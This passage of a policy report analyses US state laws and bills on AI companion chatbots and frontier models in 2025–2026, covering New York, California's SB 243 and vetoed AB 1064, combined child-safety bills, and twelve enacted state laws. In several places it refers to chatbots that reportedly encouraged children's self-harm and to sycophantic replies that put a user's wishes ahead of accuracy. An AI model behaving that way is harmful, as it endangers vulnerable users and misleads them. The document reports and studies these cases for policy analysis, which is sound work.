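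*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) applies to an "AI companion", a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these features with "and", so a chatbot that never asks unprompted emotional questions seems to fall outside it. The law also excludes customer-service bots, systems that a business uses internally, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant such as ChatGPT could try to rely on that last exclusion.

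An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must then refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours as it continues. These duties apply to users of every age, so the operator does not need to know which users are children.

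Only the attorney general can sue under the statute. A court can impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

### What SB 243 requires

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. New York's definition depends on how a company designed a system, while California's depends on what the system can do. ChatGPT probably qualifies in California because people use it for company.

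The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), excludes three kinds of product:

- a bot that people use only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- a character in a video game that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
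- a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, that doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

The word "only" makes the first exclusion narrow. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the law might cover a bank's financial coach or a "study buddy" that encourages students, if the bot could also meet a social need.

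**Notices.** An operator must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. This is weaker than New York's rule, because an operator may owe no notice to users of an app that openly sells AI characters. Those users can still become attached to a chatbot they know is artificial. Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

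**The crisis protocol.** An operator may not let a chatbot engage with anyone unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it online. After Newsom signed the bill, Garcia said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The statute does not guarantee this, because it sets no standard for how often the protocol must work.

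If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, it must also remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A minor whose sessions last less than three hours may never see this reminder.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing sexually explicit images to a known minor or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. Erotic role-play in text might fall outside both prohibitions, although Garcia's and Montoya's complaints concerned conversations of that general kind.

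All these protections depend on what the operator knows. Critics told Axios (*California's next AI chatbots fight*) that companies could easily claim not to know which users were children. AB 1043, which Newsom signed in the same season, may reduce this problem. It requires operating systems and app stores to provide signals about users' ages, and an operator that receives such a signal will find it harder to claim it didn't know a user was a child.

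From July 1, 2027, each operator must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, so the first figures should cover 2026. It must also describe the operator's protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for keeping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. It must not identify users. The office will post data from the reports online.

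Those figures will be hard to interpret. A rise in referrals could mean more users were in distress or the company had become better at detecting it. Operators don't have to report how many users they have, so outsiders may be unable to calculate a rate. They also don't have to report how often a chatbot gave a dangerous answer. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but doesn't name any.

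**Private lawsuits.** Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator violated the act can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The act does not define what counts as a single violation. If each missed reminder counts as one, a child who could show an injury could claim $50,000 for 50 missed reminders. If the whole failure counts as one violation, the minimum would be $1,000.

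The minimum matters most for lesser injuries, because a family that proved a chatbot had caused a death would normally claim far more in actual damages. The act also leaves older legal claims in place, so families can still sue for negligence or a defective product. A separate law that Newsom signed, AB 316, bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously.

### How SB 243 lost its first supporters

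SB 243 followed a path much like SB 53's. Amendments late in the session removed a requirement for outside audits and added the exemptions for video games and smart speakers. Two people briefed on the discussions told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the amendments, and Padilla said he had worked with the office "very collaboratively".

Days before the final vote, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support. So did the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. The pediatricians feared the weakened bill would mislead parents into thinking their children were protected and set a bad precedent for other states.

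Two trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, moved the other way and came to accept SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064. TechNet and the American Innovators Network continued to oppose both bills. Padilla told his critics that he too wanted the strongest possible protections, but that a bill protects nobody unless it becomes law. SB 243 passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3.

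### AB 1064 and the ban on dangerous capabilities

As introduced, Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI and children would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots, social scoring and some uses of facial recognition, and required developers to classify their systems by risk to children. Amendments on September 5, 2025 removed its limits on training AI with children's data and its whistleblower protections, according to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The final version covered only companion chatbots.

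It would have forbidden an operator to offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering mental health therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
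- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- optimising engagement at the expense of these safeguards.

Bauer-Kahan took her definition of a companion chatbot from New York but narrowed one of its exclusions. New York excludes systems *primarily* designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, while AB 1064 would have excluded them only if this was their *sole* purpose. According to the legislature's analysis, the bill covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate a relationship, such as the version of ChatGPT that Raine used.

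| | New York's law | SB 243 | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users protected | Everyone | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Minors |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | None |
| Self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect it, and referral | Published protocol, including referral | No access for minors if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage it |
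| Duty to work out a user's age | No | No | In effect, from 2027 |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured people | Attorney general, harmed children and their parents |
| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation to the state; actual and punitive damages to the child |

SB 243 requires operators to take certain measures, such as maintaining a crisis protocol. An operator with a sound protocol may well have complied with the law even if its chatbot once fails to recognise a child's distress and encourages her to hurt herself.

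AB 1064 would have banned chatbots for children based on what the chatbots were capable of. If the same operator could have foreseen such a reply, it would have broken the law just by offering the chatbot to children. Its careful protocol would have mattered only to the extent that it made the reply unforeseeable. The attorney general could also have sued before the chatbot harmed anyone.

Language models produce varied and partly unpredictable text, so a developer can make a bad reply rare but can seldom rule it out. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in one of every million conversations with children, and children had 20 million conversations with it each month, the operator should expect about 20 such replies a month, which makes them foreseeable in a statistical sense.

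A court might have read "foreseeably" more leniently, as covering only dangers that reasonable testing would reveal. But the bill set no acceptable failure rate and named no test. According to its own findings, safeguards work less well in long conversations, so an operator that allowed them would have struggled to argue that a failure was unforeseeable. SB 1047, by comparison, would have blocked a model's release only if the risk was unreasonable.

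A capability ban's strength is that a company cannot satisfy it with paperwork. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media made this point in StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. He said AB 1064 would have barred companies from distributing a companion that promoted self-harm to children, while SB 243 "doesn't prevent that from happening". The ban would also have let engineers choose their methods and made the company responsible for failures, since it knows far more about its product than a parent does.

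### Industry's objections

A coalition led by CCIA argued that AB 1064 would in practice bar minors from general-purpose AI. It said companies facing large penalties and private lawsuits would exclude everyone under 18, and Californian students would lose AI tutors, translators and language-learning tools. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool outside the bill's definition.

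That last claim goes too far. The definition required all three features, so a company could have kept a tutoring bot outside it by preventing the bot from asking unprompted emotional questions. Bauer-Kahan also said that the bill would have allowed educational tools. The objection is stronger for general assistants, which often remember users and discuss personal matters. Companion features also regularly appear in products with other purposes, according to the bill's own findings. A company would have had to build a more limited version for minors and reliably determine who should get it.

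The coalition also called the standards subjective. It argued that weight-loss tips might help most users but encourage a child's eating disorder if the chatbot had no information about it. It also asked how a chatbot that could not put a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy should answer a seven-year-old who asks about Santa Claus, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die.

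The weight-loss example is not very convincing, because ordinary advice is quite different from encouraging disordered eating. The questions about accuracy expose a flaw in the bill's drafting. Excessive flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can be dangerous when a user is suicidal or delusional, but a kind answer to a frightened child may also put comfort ahead of blunt fact. The bill gave courts no way to tell the two apart except by judging each conversation.

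### The lobbying

Newspapers widely reported that technology companies spent $2.5 million on lobbying, a figure from Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group that supported AB 1064. According to Newsday (2025), the companies spent at least that much in the first six months of the session, on a whole group of AI bills. *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* (Wu, 2025) describes the figure as their spending on lobbying in Sacramento generally. It is therefore a poor measure of what they spent against AB 1064, because it includes work on other bills but leaves out the weeks before the vote and the veto, when the fight was probably most intense.

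Lima-Strong's figures from state filings are more specific, although they also cover several bills. In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. On the other side, Common Sense Media reported just over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The American Innovators Network also spent more than $50,000 on digital advertisements in three months, including over two dozen that attacked AB 1064 as harmful to classrooms.

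Bauer-Kahan later said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) could not verify this precisely, but found that Google had spent more than $3 million in Sacramento in 2025 and Meta nearly $5 million. Both companies' spending jumped in the second half of the year, and both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on.

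Despite the lobbying, the Senate passed AB 1064 by 31 votes to 6 and the Assembly gave final approval by 60 to 8, with support from some Republicans. Both majorities exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature did not override the governor's veto.

### Newsom's decision

On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 as part of a package on children and technology. He said chatbots and social media could educate and connect people, but without "real guardrails" they could also exploit and endanger children (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children*, 2025). He wanted California to remain a leader in AI while holding companies accountable.

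Hours later he vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message he called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" and supported its aim, but feared that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that adolescents needed to learn to use AI safely and judge its output, and that the state could not prepare them for a future full of AI by keeping them away from it. He also said that SB 243 already dealt with the problem.

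His objection to AB 1064 differed from the one he had made to SB 1047 a year earlier. He had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how people used a model, whereas AB 1064 was aimed at one use and one vulnerable group. Unlike SB 53 and SB 243, both SB 1047 and AB 1064 could have kept a product off the market because of what it might do.

Newsom's fear of a total ban was reasonable for general assistants, at least until companies had built versions for minors. It was less reasonable for apps whose main purpose is artificial friendship or romance. AB 1064 was meant to keep children off those apps if their operators could not stop a character from encouraging a child's suicide. A narrower bill might have distinguished between the two kinds of product, but neither SB 243 nor AB 1064 did.

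In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto on industry pressure. Its chief executive, James Steyer, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger". *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Bauer-Kahan was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech" over bereaved families. The governor's reasons closely resembled the industry's arguments, but that doesn't show that lobbying changed his mind. OpenAI praised him for signing SB 243, and Padilla called the law a "bedrock for further regulation".

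Bauer-Kahan said she was willing to work with Newsom's administration on another bill. Newsom had promised in his veto message to develop one with the legislature in 2026. Common Sense Media later sought such a law through a ballot measure, and Padilla through a new bill, SB 1119.

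## Bills that joined catastrophic risk and child safety (January to April 2026)

California passed one law for frontier models and another for companion chatbots. In early 2026, legislators in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois tried to cover both subjects in combined bills, none of which became law. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* describes the bills as building on the frontier laws of California and New York.

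The bills are worded so similarly that they probably share a template. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, argued for AI safety rules of this kind in Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor, the project's policy director, told senators that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide, and that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might give novices meaningful help in building biological weapons.

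Sponsors in Republican states also had a political reason to combine catastrophic risk and child safety. They hoped their bills would fit the child safety exception in President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Tennessee's sponsors presented theirs as protection for children and families, according to UCB Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*.

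### One structure for two risks

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored Utah's HB 286 and revised it on January 28. The revised text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required a large frontier developer to publish a "public safety plan" covering the same ten matters as a safety plan in California. A large frontier developer that also ran a popular chatbot would have had to publish a child protection plan describing how it assessed and reduced risks to children, used outsiders to check that work, followed recognised standards, responded to incidents, updated the plan and made sure its staff carried it out.

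The child protection plan had fewer requirements than the catastrophic risk plan. For catastrophic risk, a company had to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how it reviewed the risks before deciding to release a model. The child protection plan needed neither, so a company could have complied without stating how much danger to children would make it delay releasing a chatbot.

The company would also have had to publish a summary of its child-safety assessments before putting a new or substantially modified model into its chatbot. The requirement would have covered any foundation model, including one far below the frontier threshold. But a change to the product alone, such as a new character or more frequent notifications, would not have required a new summary.

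The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) merged the two plans into one "public safety and child protection plan". Some parts applied to frontier developers, some to chatbot companies and some to both. Illinois also merged the plans, while Tennessee kept them separate.

Companies would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident or a "child safety incident". Reports would have gone to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in Utah and to the attorney general in the other three states. The bills were stricter than SB 53 on frontier incidents because they would have required companies to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

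All four bills also copied California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that put someone in imminent danger, but they applied it only to critical safety incidents. A company that discovered its chatbot was encouraging a particular child to kill himself would therefore have had 15 days to tell the state. This looks like an oversight, since the child may need help immediately.

SB 53 gives its special whistleblower protection only to staff who deal with critical safety incidents. The Utah and Nebraska bills would have protected any employee who reasonably believed that the company had broken the act or posed a specific and substantial danger to the public or to a minor. Neither bill set a minimum number of casualties, so the same rule could have protected an engineer who learned that a chatbot was harming one child and a colleague worried about biological weapons.

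Utah's bill protected reports made to the state office or through a company's internal channel. Nebraska's also protected reports to federal authorities. Under Utah's bill, an employee who proved retaliation could have received double back pay, but one who sued without a reasonable basis might have had to pay the company's legal costs. Illinois's bill relied mostly on the state's existing Whistleblower Act. LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026), a detailed summary of Tennessee's bill as it stood in March, lists no protection against retaliation.

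Utah's bill set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Nebraska and Illinois bills set maximums of $1 million for a large frontier developer and $50,000 for a chatbot company. Each of these two limits is the same share of the minimum annual revenue at which the bills would cover that type of company. Families could not have sued under any of the four bills, but they could still have brought existing claims such as negligence.

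### The "if a human had done it" test

The combined bills had to define harm to children as well as catastrophic risk. Utah's bill defined a child safety risk as a material and foreseeable risk that a model, when used in the company's own chatbot, will behave towards a minor in a way that would count as intentional or reckless harm if a human did it. The harm could be death, bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress.

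Intention and recklessness are states of mind. A person is reckless, roughly, if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway without good reason. It is unclear whether software can have either, and the engineers who built it may never have imagined the conversation. The test avoids both problems because it depends on how the law would judge a person who had sent the same messages.

If a human friend read for weeks that a 15-year-old girl wanted to hurt herself, and then encouraged her to do it, the friend would be at least reckless. A company's plan would therefore have had to address the same behaviour by a chatbot.

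Sewell Setzer's last exchange is a harder case, because the danger in it might have been clear only to someone who remembered his earlier messages. The bills do not specify how much the imaginary human remembers, or whether that person knows the user is a child. The test covers harm that builds up over many conversations if that person knows everything the company has stored, but much less if they know only the current chat.

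The phrase "severe emotional distress" echoes an old ground for lawsuits, intentional infliction of emotional distress, which also requires extreme and outrageous conduct. The bills left out that requirement, so less extreme conduct might have counted. But the test would probably have excluded most gradual dependence, because a child who grows dependent on a chatbot and stops seeing her friends may not be in severe distress, at least while the relationship lasts. It would also have excluded sexual conversations that caused no injury or severe distress, although sexual conversations were central to some of the lawsuits against Character.AI.

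Vague wording matters less in the combined bills than it did in California's AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering some chatbots to children. The combined bills would only have required a company to assess the risk and explain what it was doing about it. A company that misjudged a borderline case would seldom have been penalized if it had an honest plan and followed it.

The test is more awkward for incident reports, because a company would have had to decide whether its own chatbot had treated a child as a reckless person would, and then tell the state. Utah and Nebraska would have let officials keep the reports from the public, but company lawyers would still have had a strong reason to conclude that an incident did not meet the test. Illinois narrowed the duty further by counting only death or bodily injury as a child safety incident.

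### Which companies the bills covered

The four bills defined a "covered chatbot" in nearly the same way, as one that gives humanlike responses generated by a foundation model, is likely to attract minors and has at least one million monthly users. The bills differed on which companies had obligations for these chatbots.

Utah's bill required a child protection plan only from large frontier developers that ran such a chatbot. Nebraska's also covered "large chatbot providers", meaning companies that offered a covered chatbot in the state and, together with their affiliates, had annual revenue of at least $25 million, whether or not they had trained a model. The table shows who would have had to plan for risks to children; the companion apps in it are hypothetical.

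| Company | Utah's HB 286 | Nebraska's LB 1083 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |
| Google or Meta, for a general chatbot | Only if the company has trained a frontier model | Yes |
| Companion app with $40 million revenue and 3 million users, running on another company's model | No | Yes |
| Companion app with $10 million revenue and 3 million users | No | No |
| Companion app with $40 million revenue and 600,000 users | No | No |
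| Frontier developer that only sells other companies access to its model | No | No |

Utah's rule would have covered OpenAI, which Adam Raine's parents sued. It would have covered Character.AI, whose app Setzer used, only if the company had trained a frontier model and earned $500 million a year. This is a serious weakness in a child-safety measure, because it leaves out many companies that specialise in companion chatbots. Nebraska's rule would have covered Character.AI once its revenue reached $25 million. Most of the hundreds of smaller companion apps would probably have been outside both rules.

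Nebraska's bill did not specify where the million users had to be. If only Nebraskans counted, hardly any chatbot would have qualified, since the state has about two million people. The bill would have let the attorney general update the revenue and computing thresholds every year, which no official can do under SB 53.

Illinois and Tennessee also used the $25 million figure, but their bills contained a drafting error. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261) required large chatbot providers to plan for child safety risks, but defined such a risk as one from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. Read literally, the bill would have required a companion-app company that was not a frontier developer to write a plan for risks it could not have. LegiList gives the same definition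 for Tennessee's bill. A court might have read the definition more broadly to avoid making the duty pointless, but Nebraska's drafters had already solved the problem by referring to any covered chatbot.

### Utah and the White House memo

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without explaining why.

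Axios' *Scoop* reports that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate. White House officials also spoke to Fiefia several times over two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward. According to a source who cited those conversations, the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and one told Fiefia that nothing he could do would satisfy them. Fiefia responded publicly that he hoped to find common ground, but that any responsible AI policy had to include transparency and accountability.

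The legislature adjourned on March 6 without passing HB 286. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* attributes the bill's failure to the White House. The timing supports that explanation, as does the fact that the memo went to someone with great influence over which bills the Senate considered. If the White House was responsible, the child protection plan was not enough to overcome its opposition. It is unclear from the memo whether the White House objected to that plan, the frontier rules or both.

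Federal opposition may not explain the defeat of HB 438, a separate Utah bill on companion chatbots that contained no frontier rules. It passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate. KSL reports no White House campaign against it and gives no reason for the defeat. Some senators may have had their own doubts about regulating chatbots, or the memo may have made them wary of any AI bill.

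Fiefia said that he would use the months between sessions to refine his approach with industry and others.

### Tennessee's unanimous House

Tennessee's bill got further. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) records no votes against it in three House committees. The full House passed it 94 to 0 on April 16.

The White House took a different approach to Tennessee's bill. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) relies on Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at the Secure AI Project, who told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the version before the Senate incorporated its comments. He argued that the bill fell within the administration's exceptions for state law because it concerned transparency and child safety and did not dictate how companies built their models.

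It is unclear what the White House changed. StateScoop found that amendments, including revenue and user thresholds, had greatly narrowed the bill, but could not establish which amendments came from the White House. At least some of the thresholds predate the April version. The Memphis Flyer had described the limits of one million users and $500 million in revenue by mid-March, and LegiList's March summary also includes the $25 million figure. Doris supported the bill, so he had an interest in presenting it as acceptable to the administration.

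NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told a Senate committee on April 6 that the child-safety exception was narrow, and that the rules on catastrophic risk fell well outside it and would invite a federal lawsuit. If NetChoice is right, combining the two subjects in one bill does not protect the catastrophic-risk rules, and may expose the child-safety rules to a lawsuit they could have avoided.

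NetChoice also raised a constitutional objection to both the catastrophic risk and child safety parts of the bills. Courts are more tolerant of laws that make companies disclose plain facts than of laws that make them express opinions. NetChoice argued that a safety plan requires opinions, because a company has to judge which risks matter and how to manage them. The strength of this argument depends partly on how much of the plan's content a state dictates. The combined bills listed topics and let the company decide what to say about them, but a company that preferred to publish nothing would still have had to publish a plan.

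Its economic examples were much weaker. It said a Nashville health-care start-up with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding would have to hire auditors and assess catastrophic risks. Such a firm would have been far below every revenue threshold in the bill. LegiList's summary also includes no compulsory audit, only a requirement that companies describe how they used outside assessors.

In *HB 1898* (2026), a letter sent on April 10, CCIA objected that the bill imposed design requirements on models before release, whereas companies usually build parental controls and age-appropriate settings into products. This misdescribes the bill as LegiList summarises it, because the child safety plan concerned a chatbot that the public could use, and a company could have listed its parental controls in that plan as safeguards. CCIA had a better point about general-purpose models. Many products share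 such a model, so a developer testing it cannot foresee every way in which an operator will present it to children.

By then the bill also contained a clause that would cancel it once Congress enacted a federal AI framework. CCIA replied that Congress might take years and that companies would bear the costs in the meantime.

On April 15, the day before the House vote, the Senate sent its version, SB 2171, back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists three amendments filed in the previous five days and marks the bill dead on April 24. The public record does not give senators' reasons. The White House's review did not secure the bill's passage.

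Tennessee legislators also scaled back other chatbot proposals, turning two of them into studies, according to the *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, the state's commission on intergovernmental relations. One proposal would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that could encourage self-harm, much as AB 1064 would have. The other would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI system in a way that might lead it to encourage suicide. The commission expects to approve the first study in January 2027.

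### Illinois's stricter version

Illinois's SB 3261 was the most demanding of the four bills. It would have required a large frontier developer to publish a plan that, if followed, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. It would also have barred the developer from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk, reviving the most disputed idea in California's SB 1047.

Every year, an outside auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its plan and whether its redactions were reasonable. The auditor would also have identified any passage too unclear to check, which would have discouraged vague promises. But the audits applied only to large frontier developers, so nobody would have audited a companion-app company's promises about children.

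The combined bill stalled in both chambers. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) shows that the House version went back to the Rules Committee on March 27, although ten more members became co-sponsors on May 8. The Senate version was still in committee in mid-May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, presented it at the April hearing alongside one bill restricting AI features for minors and another covering only frontier developers, Cutinello reports. She then separated the frontier rules from the child protection plan and moved ahead with a different frontier bill, SB 315. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances new AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* describes SB 315 in terms of infrastructure, cybersecurity and public safety. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models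 advances*, reports that the bill passed the Senate in May as part of a larger package on AI.

### Nebraska's two bills

The closest comparison between a combined bill and an ordinary chatbot bill comes from Nebraska, where the same committee heard both on February 9, three days before the White House wrote to Utah. The combined bill was Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083. The chatbot bill, Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 1185, regulated how chatbots talk to users, especially minors.

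The Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered* summarises the hearing. Storer called her bill a "light approach" that would not burden start-ups, and said it complied with the president's order because states could still protect minors. Doris said most legislators lacked the expertise to write technical rules for AI, so companies should write their own standards and the state should enforce them. Bebe Strnad, from the attorney general's office, supported the bill for similar reasons.

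Bostar argued that children could mistake a chatbot for a person or come to depend on it emotionally. Mary Pipher, a clinical psychologist, warned about children who use chatbots as therapists. Emily Allen of Tech Nebraska, an industry association, liked that the bill allowed no private lawsuits and did not automatically make developers liable for what other companies built with their models.

Nobody testified against either bill. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) lists support from the Secure AI Project, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the attorney general's office, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. The Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists support from Tech Nebraska, the Greater Omaha Chamber and Google, which was also drafting chatbot bills in other states. The committee advanced LB 1185 by 8 votes to 0 and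 LB 1083 by 7 to 0, with one senator absent.

But the committee had first amended LB 1083, replacing its entire text with that of LB 939, a chatbot bill by Senator Dave Murman. Under the new text, operators of humanlike chatbots would have owed users a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put users' interests before their own profits. They would also have had to verify users' ages and keep minors from using humanlike features. Users or their parents could have sued for $100 to $10,000 per incident.

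The 7-to-0 vote is therefore not evidence that the committee supported safety plans. The committee also does not seem to have found LB 1083 too burdensome, since the replacement was much harsher on chatbot companies. The committee's statement gives no reason for replacing the bill's text. One clue is that the Family Alliance and the Catholic Conference had testified for both Storer's bill and Murman's. If they cared mainly about children, they had little reason to defend the frontier rules, and the new text gave them more of what they wanted.

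LB 1083 died, but the chatbot rules in Bostar's LB 1185 became law as part of LB 525, a bill on the privacy of farm data. Senator Mike Jacobson, who chaired the committee, had introduced LB 525 at the governor's request. The legislature passed the combined bill 49 to 0, and the governor approved it on April 14. Because senators were also voting on farm data, the unanimous vote is an imperfect measure of support for the chatbot rules.

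Google's backing may have helped LB 1185, since a company with much to lose had accepted the terms. Being included in a bill that the governor wanted must have helped too. The committee statements don't show how much each of these mattered. They record only public testimony, so a company that privately opposed LB 1083 would not appear in them.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) applies to software that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation". It exempts voice assistants, customer-service bots, tools limited to a narrow topic, and chat features inside other kinds of app. It sets no minimum for users or revenue, so it covers small companion apps that LB 1083 would not have covered.

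For users whom an operator knows, or is reasonably certain, to be minors, the operator must:

- display a permanent notice that they are talking to AI, or repeat the notice at the start of each session and at least every three hours;
- avoid giving rewards at unpredictable intervals in order to increase use;
- take reasonable measures against sexual content, romantic innuendo and statements that simulate emotional dependence;
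- offer tools for managing privacy and account settings.

Some of these rules deal with emotional attachment more directly than LB 1083's test of reckless harm does. But the law requires no published risk assessment, outside evaluation, incident report or whistleblower protection. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of at least $1,000 per violation, up to a total of $500,000 per operator.

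The law requires a protocol for responding when a user brings up suicide, including reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service. Unlike SB 243, it does not expressly require operators to prevent a chatbot from producing content that encourages self-harm. The chatbot rules take effect on July 1, 2027.

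## Companion-chatbot laws spread to a dozen states (March to August 2026)

Ten states, including Nebraska, enacted companion-chatbot laws in 2026, after New York and California did so in 2025. Legislators in 34 states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by mid-March, but most such bills failed. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a list of state bills from the consumer group Public Citizen, marked about 50 as dead by June 23. Arizona's legislature passed a bill, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

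*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws as they stood on September 1, when only three were in force.

| State | Law | In force | Chatbots covered | Extra rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | S3008C | November 5, 2025 | Those that sustain a relationship | No |
| California | SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes |
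| Hawaii | SB 3001 | By September 2026 | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes |
| Colorado | HB 1263 | January 1, 2027 | Any that mainly simulate conversation | Yes |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | January 1, 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes |
| Washington | HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes |
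| Georgia | SB 540 | July 1, 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Yes |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | July 1, 2027 | Any that mainly simulate conversation | Yes |
| Idaho | S 1297 | 2027 | Any that mainly simulate conversation | Yes |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | 2027 | Any that mainly simulate conversation | Yes |
| Rhode Island | S 2195 | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | No |

The laws' main requirements concern notices, the protection of minors, crisis protocols and claims to be a professional. States often word these requirements similarly, but small differences change what an operator has to do.

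### Notices

All twelve laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to software. Oregon's rule for adults is among the weakest. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to notify adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and never requires them to repeat the notice. SB 243 uses the same reasonable-person test.

Washington has the strictest rule. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a notice to every user at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours. The interval falls to one hour if the operator knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks directly. Several other states forbid such claims only in conversations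 with minors.

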